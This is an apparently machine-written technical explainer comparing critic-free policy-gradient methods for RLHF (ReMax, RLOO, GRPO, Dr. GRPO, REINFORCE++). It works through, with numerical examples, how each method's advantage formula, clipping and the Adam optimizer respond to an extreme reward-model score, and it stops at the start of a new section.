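# Critic-free policy-gradient methods for language models and their sensitivity to extreme reward scores

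## How do critic-free methods turn a reward score into an update?

Critic-free policy-gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms for adjusting a language model after its initial training. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring function rates them, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters so that highly rated responses become more probable. The long-standing default algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also trains a second neural network, the critic, to predict the score a response is likely to get. Critic-free methods omit the critic and use only the scores. They are based on REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and the best known are ReMax, RLOO and GRPO.

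Critic-free methods compute the update directly from the reward scores. Whether a score far from the others for the same prompt dominates the update therefore depends on what the method subtracts from each score and what, if anything, it divides by. Reward models trained on human preferences sometimes produce such extreme scores, both for responses that deserve them and for responses that do not.

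### From human preferences to a training signal

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) is a textbook that covers them in detail. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and use them to train a reward model. This is a network, usually a language model with one extra output layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning.

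That third step is a loop. The training program draws a batch of prompts. The language model, now called the policy, samples one or more complete responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores each response. An optimizer uses the scores to adjust the policy's parameters, and the loop repeats with fresh responses, often for thousands of batches. The policy is a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x, and r(x, y) is the score.

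The reward model gives each response one score and does not separately score its tokens, the word fragments from which the policy builds its text. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Back to Basics* that one can just as well treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward, and most critic-free methods do so. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which a rule computes, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This changes the range of numbers that can enter the update formulas, but not the formulas themselves.

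### The policy gradient and its baseline

Training aims to raise the expected score. For one prompt, the expected score is the sum over all possible responses of probability times score, Σ π(y | x) r(x, y). Only the probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient is Σ ∇π(y | x) r(x, y). Nobody can enumerate every possible response, but the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy itself samples:

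∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

This is the REINFORCE gradient. The factor ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more probable. The score sets how far the update moves in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the score is negative.

In this bare form, the method is noisy. Suppose two sampled responses score 101 and 99 on a prompt where the typical response scores 100. Both scores are large and positive, so the update pushes hard towards both responses, even the one that is worse than average. These pushes cancel over enough samples, because probabilities must sum to one and the better response gains slightly more than the worse one, but they don't cancel over a batch of realistic size. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, found that bare REINFORCE failed to raise the scores of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and attributed the failure to the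 high variance of its gradients.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, a number that stands for the score one should have expected. With b = 100 the two responses get weights of +1 and −1. The signed weight that a response finally carries into the update is its advantage, A. Subtracting b does not shift the gradient on average, as long as b does not depend on the sampled response, because its expected contribution is zero:

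E[ b ∇log π(y | x) ] = b Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b ∇Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

Cai (2025) gives the same proof token by token in *One Framework to Rule Them All*. The baseline may depend on the prompt and on the current state of the policy, so many designs are possible. A baseline that closely tracks the expected score removes most of the noise.

PPO uses the critic's predictions as its baseline. At each token of a response, the critic predicts the remaining reward, and it is trained by regression on the rewards received. In the simplest version, the advantage at a token is the reward obtained minus the critic's prediction at that token, so tokens in the same response can have different advantages.

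The critic is usually as large as the policy, and Li and colleagues estimate that it accounts for roughly half of PPO's GPU memory use. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on four 80-gigabyte GPUs, PPO ran out of memory unless they moved part of the data off the GPUs. When they did this for both methods, the backward pass (the computation of gradients) took 52.9 seconds per iteration under PPO and 25.8 under ReMax. ReMax also generates a second response for each prompt, which offset a little of this saving by raising generation time from 5.1 to 10.6 seconds.

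They also argued that RLHF has little need for a critic. In robotics or a board game, an outcome can take a long time to observe, and chance events may affect it. A language model of moderate size finishes a response in a few seconds, and a reward model always gives the same text the same score, so one can estimate the expected score on a prompt by sampling another response and scoring it.

### The advantage formulas

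The policy samples a group of G responses for one prompt, and these responses receive scores r₁, …, r_G. The methods differ in how they turn each score rᵢ into the advantage Aᵢ.

The oldest baseline is an average score over many prompts. One version subtracts the mean score of the current batch, while Ahmadian and colleagues used a moving average of all scores so far in training. Both take little compute and need only one response per prompt, but they don't account for the fact that some prompts tend to get higher scores than others.

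ReMax fixes this by generating one extra response per prompt greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, and subtracting its score from the sampled response's score. The greedy response depends on the prompt and the policy but not on the sample, so the gradient stays unbiased. Li and colleagues conjectured that the subtraction lowers variance fairly widely, but they proved it only for a toy case in which the response is one token with two options and the better option has a probability of at most one half.

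REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses and uses the mean score of the others as each response's baseline. Leaving out the response's own score keeps the baseline independent of it. Kool and colleagues proposed the estimator in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to RLHF. In RLOO, the policy learns from every response it generates, whereas ReMax uses the greedy response only for comparison.

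*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. This operation is called group standardization below. The stated rationale was that reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same question, so an advantage based on the same kind of comparison suits them. The original experiments sampled 64 responses per question, far more than the four or eight common in later work.

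A year later came Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). It keeps the group mean and drops the division by the standard deviation. (It also drops a second division, by the length of the response, which GRPO applies when it adds up the loss over tokens. That one affects how long responses grow and has no bearing on how scores compare.) What remains is almost exactly RLOO. If r̄ is the mean of the whole group and r̄₋ᵢ the mean of the other G−1 scores, then r̄ = (rᵢ + (G−1) r̄₋ᵢ)/G, and so

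rᵢ − r̄ = ((G−1)/G) · (rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ)

The Dr. GRPO advantage is (G−1)/G times the RLOO advantage. The factor is 0.75 for a group of four and 0.98 for a group of 64. Because it is the same for every response and every prompt, a small change in the learning rate absorbs it. Lambert derives the identity, as does the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses a rescaling to include RLOO in an account of the whole family based on the group standard deviation. The proof above requires a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response. Dr. GRPO's group mean does depend on it, since it includes rᵢ, but this only shrinks the average gradient by a constant factor and does not change its direction.

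Subtracting the group mean is therefore common ground. The division is what sets GRPO apart.

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses batch standardization, which subtracts the mean of the entire batch from each score and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The batch typically holds 1,024 responses or more. The main method samples as few as one response per prompt. A variant for harder reasoning tasks samples several responses per prompt and subtracts the group mean before standardizing over the batch. If each response counts once, the group-centred scores already average zero, so subtracting the batch mean changes nothing and only the division has an effect. Hu, Liu and colleagues proposed both versions partly because they regard the group's own standard deviation as a source of bias. Their paper groups RLOO with GRPO under "local normalization", which can mislead because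 the RLOO formula it prints contains no division.

The table compares the formulas on one group of four responses with scores of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0. The other numbers are invented for illustration: the greedy response scores 1.2, the batch has a mean score of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and the batch standard deviation is 1.25 after subtracting each group's mean from its scores.

| Method | Advantage of response i | Advantages in the example |
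|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, batch-mean baseline | rᵢ − batch mean | −1.5, −1.0, −0.5, 1.0 |
| ReMax | rᵢ − score of greedy response | −0.7, −0.2, 0.3, 1.8 |
| RLOO | rᵢ − mean of the other G−1 scores | −1.33, −0.67, 0, 2.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | rᵢ − group mean | −1.0, −0.5, 0, 1.5 |
| GRPO | (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | (rᵢ − batch mean) / batch standard deviation | −0.75, −0.5, −0.25, 0.5 |
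| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | (rᵢ − group mean) / batch standard deviation of the centred scores | −0.8, −0.4, 0, 1.2 |

The third response's score equals the average for its prompt. The four methods that subtract a group mean therefore give it an advantage of zero, whether or not that mean includes the response's own score. The two that subtract a batch mean give it a negative advantage, because scores for this prompt are lower than for most.

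GRPO's row looks much like Dr. GRPO's, but only because the standard deviation of this group, 0.94, is close to 1. Multiply all four scores by ten and the RLOO and Dr. GRPO advantages grow tenfold. The GRPO advantages do not move. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes no difference at this scale.)

### Where the KL penalty enters

Most RLHF training also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. Ahmadian and colleagues note that without this penalty, optimizing against the reward model makes the text less coherent. Developers add the penalty in one of two places.

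The first is the reward. RLOO replaces the score with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline and the advantage then use R in place of r. PPO also charges the penalty to the reward, one token at a time, and ReMax and the main version of REINFORCE++ likewise put it there, with variations in how they spread it over tokens.

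GRPO computes the advantage from the reward scores alone and adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, with a coefficient of β = 0.04 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments. The group-baseline version of REINFORCE++ also puts the penalty in the loss but estimates the divergence with a different formula. Hu and colleagues object that GRPO's estimator contains the ratio π_ref/π, which becomes very large when a response has become very improbable under the policy but is still likely under the reference model. Large updates can therefore come from the penalty as well as from the score.

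The placement of the KL penalty changes what its coefficient β means. Under RLOO, doubling every reward score doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty, so someone who switches reward models has to tune β again. Under GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the doubling before the advantage is combined with the penalty, so the balance between them doesn't change. But because GRPO does this separately for each group, advantages have the same typical size relative to the KL term whether a group's scores are widely spread or nearly identical.

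Many recent training runs have no KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. It argues that the penalty is meant to keep the policy near text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule that checks answers doesn't have this limitation. This is a sound reason to drop the penalty when rewards are verifiable, but it doesn't apply when they come from a learned reward model.

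### What clipping limits

GRPO and REINFORCE++ also inherit clipping from PPO, but despite its name, clipping does not limit extreme reward scores.

Clipping exists because developers like to take several gradient steps on one batch of responses. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that generated the batch. PPO therefore tracks, for each token, the ratio ρ between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that sampled it, and maximizes

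min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) A )

where clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) holds the ratio within a band around 1. With ε = 0.2, for instance, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, every ratio ρ equals 1, so the clip has no effect and each token's gradient is A ∇log π, the plain policy gradient. An advantage of 10 therefore scales the gradient by ten times as much as an advantage of 1. On later steps, the clip sets a token's gradient to zero if A is positive and ρ is above 1+ε, or if A is negative and ρ is below 1−ε. In every other case, as Lambert shows region by region, the gradient is not clipped and remains proportional to A.

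The clip limits how far repeated steps can keep moving a token's probability in the same direction, but it does not change the advantage. It also does not strictly cap the movement, because a single step with a very large advantage can move the probability well past the clipping range before the clip takes effect.

In practice, clipping the ratio often has very little effect. The *DeepSeekMath* runs used a single update after each round of sampling, so the ratio was always 1 when the optimizer computed a gradient. In PPO experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping affected an average of less than 5% of the loss per batch, and turning it off made no meaningful difference to learning. Clipping the reward score before computing advantages is a separate operation.

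### Why reward models produce extreme scores

A rule that returns 0 or 1 cannot return 40. A reward model can, and the reason lies in how it learns. For each pair of responses that a human has compared, training minimizes

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The logistic function acts on the difference between two scores during training. The score itself comes straight out of a linear layer, with nothing to squash it into a fixed range. The loss also never reaches zero. At a gap of 2 the model gives the human's choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13; at a gap of 5 the probability is above 99% and the loss is 0.007, and a wider gap still lowers it. On pairs that the model already ranks correctly, training keeps a faint pressure towards larger differences and never supplies a point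 at which to stop. Developers usually train reward models for only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting, but that sets no limit on any individual score.

Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so the loss stays the same. Human comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt, and a raw score of 4 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. Cai cites the general result that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by a term f(x) that depends on the prompt alone.

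ReMax, RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the group-baseline version of REINFORCE++ all subtract the score of a response to the same prompt, or a mean of such scores, which cancels any offset f(x) that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting a batch mean does not cancel this offset. By the baseline proof, what remains adds noise but no bias to plain REINFORCE. In single-response REINFORCE++, it also increases the batch standard deviation, by which every advantage in the batch is divided. The offset can make all of a prompt's responses look like outliers in the batch even when none has an extreme score relative to the others for that prompt.

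The last source of extreme scores is unfamiliar text. A reward model learns from responses written by an earlier model, usually the reference model or one related to it. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy away from that model, towards whatever scores well, and the further the policy moves, the less evidence the preference data provides that the scores are accurate. The KL penalty slows this drift but doesn't correct the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* addressed the problem more directly by periodically retraining the reward model on fresh samples from the current policy, mixed with 10% of the older data.

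Some unfamiliar text results from a length limit. To use hardware efficiently, training programs cut off responses that exceed a fixed number of tokens. Lambert warns that if a policy often reaches this limit, the reward model receives unfinished answers unlike its training data and scores them unpredictably. He advises scoring only responses that end properly and giving the others a penalty. If that penalty is well below the ordinary range of scores, it is also an extreme score, but one chosen by the developers.

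## What happens to the update when one score in a group is extreme?

An extreme score changes the advantage of the response that received it. Depending on the method, it can also change the advantages of other responses to the same prompt, and even of responses to other prompts.

Suppose a policy generates eight responses to one prompt and the reward model scores them 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 1.7. The mean is 1.35 and the standard deviation is 0.229. Now suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the eighth response 11.7 instead of 1.7. Let Δ be the amount added to that score, so Δ = 10. The other seven responses, which we call clean, still have scores from 1.0 to 1.6.

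The policy can still learn from the group that the response scored 1.6 is better than the one scored 1.0. This comparison is the clean contrast. A simple measure of it is the clean range, the highest advantage among the clean responses minus the lowest. The calculations below omit the KL penalty unless stated otherwise.

### Subtracting a mean: RLOO and Dr. GRPO

Under RLOO, the baseline for the eighth response is the mean of the other seven scores, 1.3, so it excludes the faulty score. The eighth response's advantage therefore rises by the full Δ, from 0.4 to 10.4. The faulty score has a weight of 1/(G−1) in each clean response's baseline, so each clean advantage falls by Δ/(G−1), or 1.43. The clean advantages ranged from −0.40 to 0.29 before the error and range from −1.83 to −1.14 after it. Because all seven fall by the same amount, the difference between the highest and lowest stays at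 0.69.

Dr. GRPO gives seven eighths of these values: 9.1 for the extreme response and −1.6 to −1.0 for the rest.

The response that scored 1.6 was the second best of the eight and had a positive advantage. Its advantage is now negative, so the update pushes its probability down. A clean response's advantage turns negative once Δ/G exceeds the response's lead over the original mean. The lead here is 0.25, so any error above 2 points is enough. The same threshold applies to every method that subtracts the group mean, because dividing by a positive number afterwards doesn't change the advantage's sign.

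RLOO's push against the clean responses does no harm on average. The faulty score does not depend on the response whose baseline it enters, so by the baseline proof its expected contribution through that baseline is zero. In any single batch, however, it adds noise, and with Δ = 10 the noise is large. The extreme response's own push does not average out. If 11.7 is the correct score for the eighth response, that large push is what the policy gradient should produce, but if the correct score is 1.7, the policy takes a large step towards a response that is barely better than the others.

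RLOO's score includes the KL penalty, so a response whose probability has moved very far from the reference model's can get an extreme score even when the reward model gives it an ordinary one.

### ReMax: an extreme sample or an extreme baseline

Under ReMax, the result depends on whether the sampled or the greedy response has the wrong score. To keep the example comparable, all eight samples here share one greedy response, which has a score of 1.4.

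If the eighth sample scores 11.7, its advantage is 10.3. The clean samples keep their original advantages, which range from −0.4 to 0.2, because no sampled score enters another sample's baseline. This method isolates a faulty sample more completely than the others discussed here.

If the samples are all scored correctly but the greedy response wrongly gets 11.4, every sample for that prompt receives an advantage of about −10. The update lowers the probability of every sample, good or bad, and shifts probability towards text the policy did not sample. If the greedy score is 10 points too low, the update reinforces every sample. Like RLOO's push against the clean responses, these errors add noise but no bias. But the original algorithm draws only one sample per prompt, so when the greedy score is 10 points too high, the prompt's entire contribution to the update is a weight of about −10 on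 a response that may have been good.

| Case | Advantage of the response scored 1.0 | Advantage of the response scored 1.6 | Advantage of the eighth response | Clean range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, no error | −0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| RLOO, eighth score 11.7 | −1.83 | −1.14 | 10.4 | 0.69 |
| ReMax, no error | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| ReMax, eighth score 11.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 10.3 | 0.6 |
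| ReMax, greedy score 11.4 | −10.4 | −9.8 | −9.7 | 0.6 |
| GRPO, no error | −1.53 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 2.62 |
| GRPO, eighth score 11.7 | −0.46 | −0.29 | 2.64 | 0.17 |

### Group standardization: GRPO

GRPO makes the same subtraction as Dr. GRPO and then divides by a standard deviation that the faulty score has inflated. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, derive the general result. Let r̄ and s be the group's original mean and standard deviation, and add Δ to the score r_j. The mean moves to r̄ + Δ/G, and the new variance is

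s_Δ² = s² + 2Δ(r_j − r̄)/G + (G−1)Δ²/G²

In the example the three terms are 0.0525, 0.875 and 10.94, so the standard deviation jumps from 0.229 to 3.44. The last term dominates when Δ is large, and s_Δ is then close to |Δ|√(G−1)/G. The extreme response lies about Δ(G−1)/G above the new mean, and each clean response lies about Δ/G below it. Dividing cancels Δ, and for a large positive error

A_extreme → √(G−1)

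A_clean → −1/√(G−1)

The difference between the advantages of two clean responses i and k is (r_i − r_k)/s_Δ, which goes to zero as s_Δ grows. The mean cancels in this difference, so only the division by s_Δ shrinks it.

For a group of eight, the advantages approach limits of 2.65 for the extreme response and −0.38 for each clean response. With Δ = 10, the example is already close to these limits. The extreme response gets 2.64 and the clean responses get −0.46 to −0.29. The range among the clean responses falls from 2.62 to 0.17, a fifteenth of its former size.

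In a group of G responses, no response's advantage can exceed √(G−1). The advantages sum to zero, and their squares sum to G (or slightly less, because of the small constant in the denominator). If one advantage is a, the others sum to −a, and their squares sum to at least a²/(G−1). So a² + a²/(G−1) cannot exceed G, and therefore a² cannot exceed G−1.

Most of the increase in the eighth response's advantage comes from the first point of error, which raises it from 1.53 to 2.45 and cuts the clean range to 1.20. An error of 100 points raises the advantage only to 2.65 but cuts the clean range to 0.02. Beyond about one point, then, a larger error adds hardly any weight to the extreme response and mostly reduces the contrast among the others. The same ceiling applies when the response deserves its extreme score. An answer that really is ten points better than the others in its group gets less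 than twice the advantage of the best response in an ordinary group.

For training with verifiable rewards, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a correct response's advantage as √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses in the group. One correct answer among eight gets √7, which is the limit above. An extreme score thus turns a graded group into a pass-or-fail group with a single pass. When a rule checks the answers, this loses no information, because the seven wrong answers all had the same reward. But when a reward model has ranked the seven clean responses, GRPO erases that ranking.

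The formula also applies when several responses exploit the same flaw. If two of eight responses receive the same huge bonus, their advantages approach √3, or about 1.73, and the other six approach −0.58. As more responses in the group exploit the flaw, each exploiting response gets less weight, and each remaining clean response is penalized more strongly.

Lone successes and lone failures have a visible effect in training. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) examined the weight on each token's gradient, which is the advantage times the probability ratio. The weights had a long positive tail on hard prompts, which the policy solved at most 30% of the time, and a heavy negative tail on easy prompts, which it solved at least 70% of the time. A few tokens therefore had a disproportionate influence, even though the rewards themselves could not be extreme.

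Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by G−1 instead of G. This changes only the limiting values. The ceiling becomes (G−1)/√G, or 2.47 for a group of eight, and the clean responses approach −1/√G.

How large must an error be to do this damage? Li, Tian and colleagues give some real magnitudes for a reward model scoring a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics answers in groups of 16. Over all the saved scores, the standard deviation was 1.165. Within a typical group it was only about 0.165, because most of the variation lay between prompts. Put these numbers into the variance formula, and suppose the error falls on a response that had an average score. An error of 1.165, a single standard deviation on the overall scale, roughly doubles the group's standard deviation and so halves the clean contrast. A score can look unremarkable on a histogram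 of the whole run and still swamp its own group. (When Li, Tian and colleagues added much larger errors to these saved scores, standard normalization kept about 4% of the clean contrast.)

Larger groups tolerate somewhat larger errors. To halve the clean contrast, an error in one score must reach 5.2 within-group standard deviations in a group of eight, and 14 in a group of 64. This tolerance grows only roughly as the square root of the group size, so sampling eight times as many responses raises it less than threefold.

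### The same direction at a different scale

For a single prompt, the advantages under RLOO and GRPO differ only by a scale factor. In the example, RLOO's advantages are 3.94 times GRPO's, and the clean range is 6.6% of the extreme response's advantage under both methods. If a batch held only this prompt and the optimizer rescaled every gradient to a fixed length, the two updates would be identical.

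What differs is how this prompt's update compares in size with everything else. Let g_j be the gradient ∇log π of the extreme response, and ḡ the mean of the same gradient over the clean responses. Averaged over the group, RLOO's update is

(update without the error) + (Δ/G)(g_j − ḡ)

The first part survives intact. The second part grows in proportion to Δ and comes to 1.25 (g_j − ḡ) in the example. GRPO's update for a large error tends to

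(√(G−1)/G)(g_j − ḡ)

which is 0.33 (g_j − ḡ) for a group of eight, however large the error. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves the same relation for right-or-wrong rewards: the update is the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong responses, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. That multiplier peaks at 0.5, for a group split evenly between right and wrong.

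Under GRPO, a faulty high score changes only its own prompt's advantages and does not produce an outsized step. The update for that prompt favors the faulty response over the other seven, and the differences among those seven shrink. They also shrink relative to GRPO's KL penalty, which is not standardized and so keeps its full strength. Under RLOO, those differences remain in the summed update, but the faulty term can outweigh them, along with the contributions of many other prompts.

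### Extreme low scores

In the opposite case, the worst response's score falls from 1.0 to −9.0. The extreme response now has a negative advantage (−2.64 under GRPO and −10.4 under RLOO), and the other seven have positive ones (0.29 to 0.46 under GRPO and 1.14 to 1.83 under RLOO). The response scored 1.1 is the second worst and previously had a negative advantage, but the update now makes it more probable. An erroneously high score therefore discourages seven acceptable responses, while an erroneously low one encourages seven responses regardless of quality, with only a slight preference for the better ones under GRPO.

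When every answer in a group is correct, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial responses with zero reward to such groups. If one is grouped with seven correct answers, normalizing by the sample standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.47 and each correct answer an advantage of 0.35. These values exactly match the earlier limits with opposite signs because the seven correct answers have identical rewards.

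Developers more often introduce extreme low scores through penalties. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response that exceeded the length limit. They chose the penalty because about 10% of the responses in early experiments were excessively repetitive and abnormally long. If such responses occurred at random, more than half of all groups of eight responses would contain at least one.

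In a group with seven wrong answers and one overlong response, all eight rewards are zero without the penalty, and the policy learns nothing from the group. With the penalty, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of 0.38. Tan and colleagues regard these positive advantages as a bias that distorts the update and lowers accuracy. They come from subtracting a baseline, so switching to RLOO would not remove them: each wrong answer would still get 0.14. The update can be defended on the grounds that it follows the developers' own ranking, which places a wrong answer above an overlong one. But the group contains no correct answer that could gain some of the probability the overlong response loses.

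PPO-style ratio clipping does not limit the effect of an extreme low score on a token whose probability has risen since sampling. If that probability has doubled, the token's gradient has a weight of 2A, where A is the advantage, so an RLOO advantage of −10.4 gives a weight of −20.8. The same rise would be clipped if the advantage were positive.

### Batch standardization: REINFORCE++

The limit of √(G−1) applies to any G numbers standardized by their own mean and standard deviation. For a batch of N scores, the limit is √(N−1), or about 32 when N is 1,024.

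If a batch of 1,024 scores has a standard deviation of 1 and one score at the mean is raised by 10, the batch mean moves by 0.01 and the standard deviation rises to 1.05. The extreme response gets an advantage of about 9.5, and all other advantages shrink by about 5%. Hu and colleagues describe batch standardization as "robust to outliers" because a large batch makes the mean and standard deviation nearly constant. Both do change little in this example, but as a result standardization reduces the extreme response's excess by only about 5%. Under GRPO, the same error in a group of eight could not produce an advantage above 2.65.

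The 5% reduction in the other advantages is small, but it affects every prompt in the batch and grows quickly with the size of the error. If the error is 100 instead of 10, the standard deviation rises to 3.3, all other advantages shrink by about 70%, and the extreme response gets an advantage of about 30.

The group-baseline version first subtracts each group's mean, which brings back RLOO's downward push on the clean responses. It also divides by a smaller number, because subtracting group means removes the variation between prompts. Li, Tian and colleagues' measurements suggest that this can be most of the variation, so a given error is larger relative to what remains. Suppose the batch consists of 128 groups of eight, each with the same spread as the example, and one of them contains the score of 11.7. The batch standard deviation of the centred scores rises from 0.229 to 0.381. The extreme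 response gets an advantage of 23.9, the clean responses in its group get −4.2 to −2.6, and advantages for the other 127 prompts shrink by 40%. The range of clean advantages in the affected group falls from 2.62 to 1.58, a far smaller loss than under GRPO.

### What gradient clipping and Adam do to these numbers

After the advantages are computed, two more operations act on the gradient of the whole batch before the parameters change. Neither operation separates the contributions of individual prompts.

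The first is gradient-norm clipping, which is separate from PPO's ratio clipping. If the gradient's length, or norm, exceeds a threshold c, the training program multiplies the gradient by c divided by that norm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.0 as the typical threshold in reinforcement learning for language models, with the norm computed over all parameters together. It warns that without clipping, one bad batch can produce a gradient a hundred times the normal size and ruin the model in a single step. Fixed thresholds come from ordinary language-model training, where *ZClip* (2025) criticizes them for failing to adapt as typical gradient norms change. Li and colleagues needed a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000 to plot the widely varying gradient norms of plain REINFORCE and ReMax.

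Clipping the gradient's length limits the damage an extreme score can do in one step, but it shrinks the contribution of every group. For the earlier batch of 128 groups, now under RLOO, we assume as a rough simplification that the gradients ∇log π of different responses are equally long and at right angles to one another. The length of each group's gradient is then proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so the group with the faulty score contributes a gradient about 15 times as long as any other. Because the groups' gradients are at right angles, their squared lengths add. If an ordinary group's gradient is one unit long, the faulty score increases the length of the whole gradient from √128 = 11.3 units to √(127 + 226) = 18.8 units, and its group supplies 64% of the squared length.

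If clipping was already active, it now multiplies every other prompt's contribution by 11.3/18.8, a loss of 40%. Batch standardization with a group baseline produced the same loss because it also divides the batch by a common measure of its size. RLOO leaves the other prompts' advantages unchanged, but clipping still reduces their influence on the update. An extreme ReMax sample or greedy score has the same effect. If gradients from ordinary prompts mostly point in the same direction, their sum is larger than estimated here and the faulty group matters less.

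GRPO largely avoids this problem. The squared advantages sum to G in any group whose scores are not all equal, so under the same simplification every such group contributes a gradient of the same length, whether or not one of its scores is extreme.

The second operation is the optimizer itself, usually Adam or a close relative. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each parameter: m, of the gradient, and v, of its square. With their default settings,

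m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

and the parameter moves by the learning rate times m/√v (after a correction that matters only early in training). Multiplying every gradient by the same constant changes m and √v equally and leaves the step as it was. A reward model whose scores are all ten times larger therefore makes little difference to RLOO under Adam, apart from the balance with the KL penalty. A single large gradient is different, because v responds to it slowly.

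Suppose a parameter's gradients usually have a size of about 1, and one step brings a gradient of 100. It adds 10 to the average m and raises v from 1 to about 11. The parameter moves by about 3 learning rates in that step, close to the limit of 3.16 that Kingma and Ba derive for a gradient that follows only zeros. Because m fades by only a tenth per step, the extreme gradient continues to affect later updates and moves the parameter by about 30 learning rates in total. v fades by only a thousandth per step, so ordinary gradients now move the parameter only 30% as far as before, and 700 steps later still only about 41% as far, which means that one faulty score can reduce the effect of later, correct scores.

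Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in *SPAM* when they inserted a gradient of 10 into a simulated stream that averaged 0.1. Adam's running average of gradients took about 50 steps to recover, and its running average of squared gradients still showed the effect after more than 200. In real training runs, they found gradient spikes up to a thousand times the typical size, and a 60-million-parameter model improved when they set the spiked gradients to zero. Those runs were pretraining on ordinary text, which has no reward scores, so they show how Adam reacts to a spike but not how often reward scores cause one.

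In the example, the error would barely change v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, because the gradient of the whole batch grows by only two thirds. A hundredfold increase would require a much more extreme score, a very small batch, or a parameter that few other responses in the batch affect. Clipping normally comes before Adam, so it also keeps most of a spike out of v. It then reduces the influence of the other prompts on the current step, instead of the spike shrinking later steps.

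Ahmadian and colleagues doubt that destructively large updates are common in RLHF. A pretrained policy concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each position, and they expect this to keep gradients well behaved. This reasoning partly applies to extreme scores. The gradient of log π is small for a token that the policy was almost certain to choose, so an extreme score on highly predictable text changes little. However, reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar text, and where the policy also gives that text low probability, the gradient is large.

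The table shows which responses are harmed when one score is too high by Δ, in groups of G responses and batches of N. If the score is too low, the directions reverse.

| Method | Response with the faulty score | Other responses to the same prompt | Responses to other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, batch-mean baseline | Advantage grows with Δ | Advantages fall by Δ/N | Advantages fall by Δ/N; clipping can shrink their share of the step |
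| RLOO | Advantage grows with Δ | Advantages fall by Δ/(G−1); clean contrast survives | Advantages unchanged; clipping can shrink their share of the step |
| Dr. GRPO | Advantage grows with Δ(G−1)/G | Advantages fall by Δ/G; clean contrast survives | Same as RLOO |
| ReMax, faulty sample | Advantage grows with Δ | No change in advantages | Same as RLOO |
| ReMax, faulty greedy response | None: the policy does not train on the greedy response | Every sample's advantage falls by Δ | Same as RLOO |
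| GRPO | Advantage stops at √(G−1) | Advantages approach −1/√(G−1); clean contrast disappears | Almost no effect |
| REINFORCE++ | Advantage grows almost with Δ at first and stops at √(N−1) | Usually none, with one response per prompt | All advantages shrink by a common factor |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | Advantage grows at first and stops at about √N | Advantages fall, and the clean contrast shrinks by the batch's common factor | All advantages shrink by the same common factor |

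## When does dividing by the group's standard deviation magnify trivial differences?

Even when no score is extreme, dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the differences between scores that lie close together, because their standard deviation is small.

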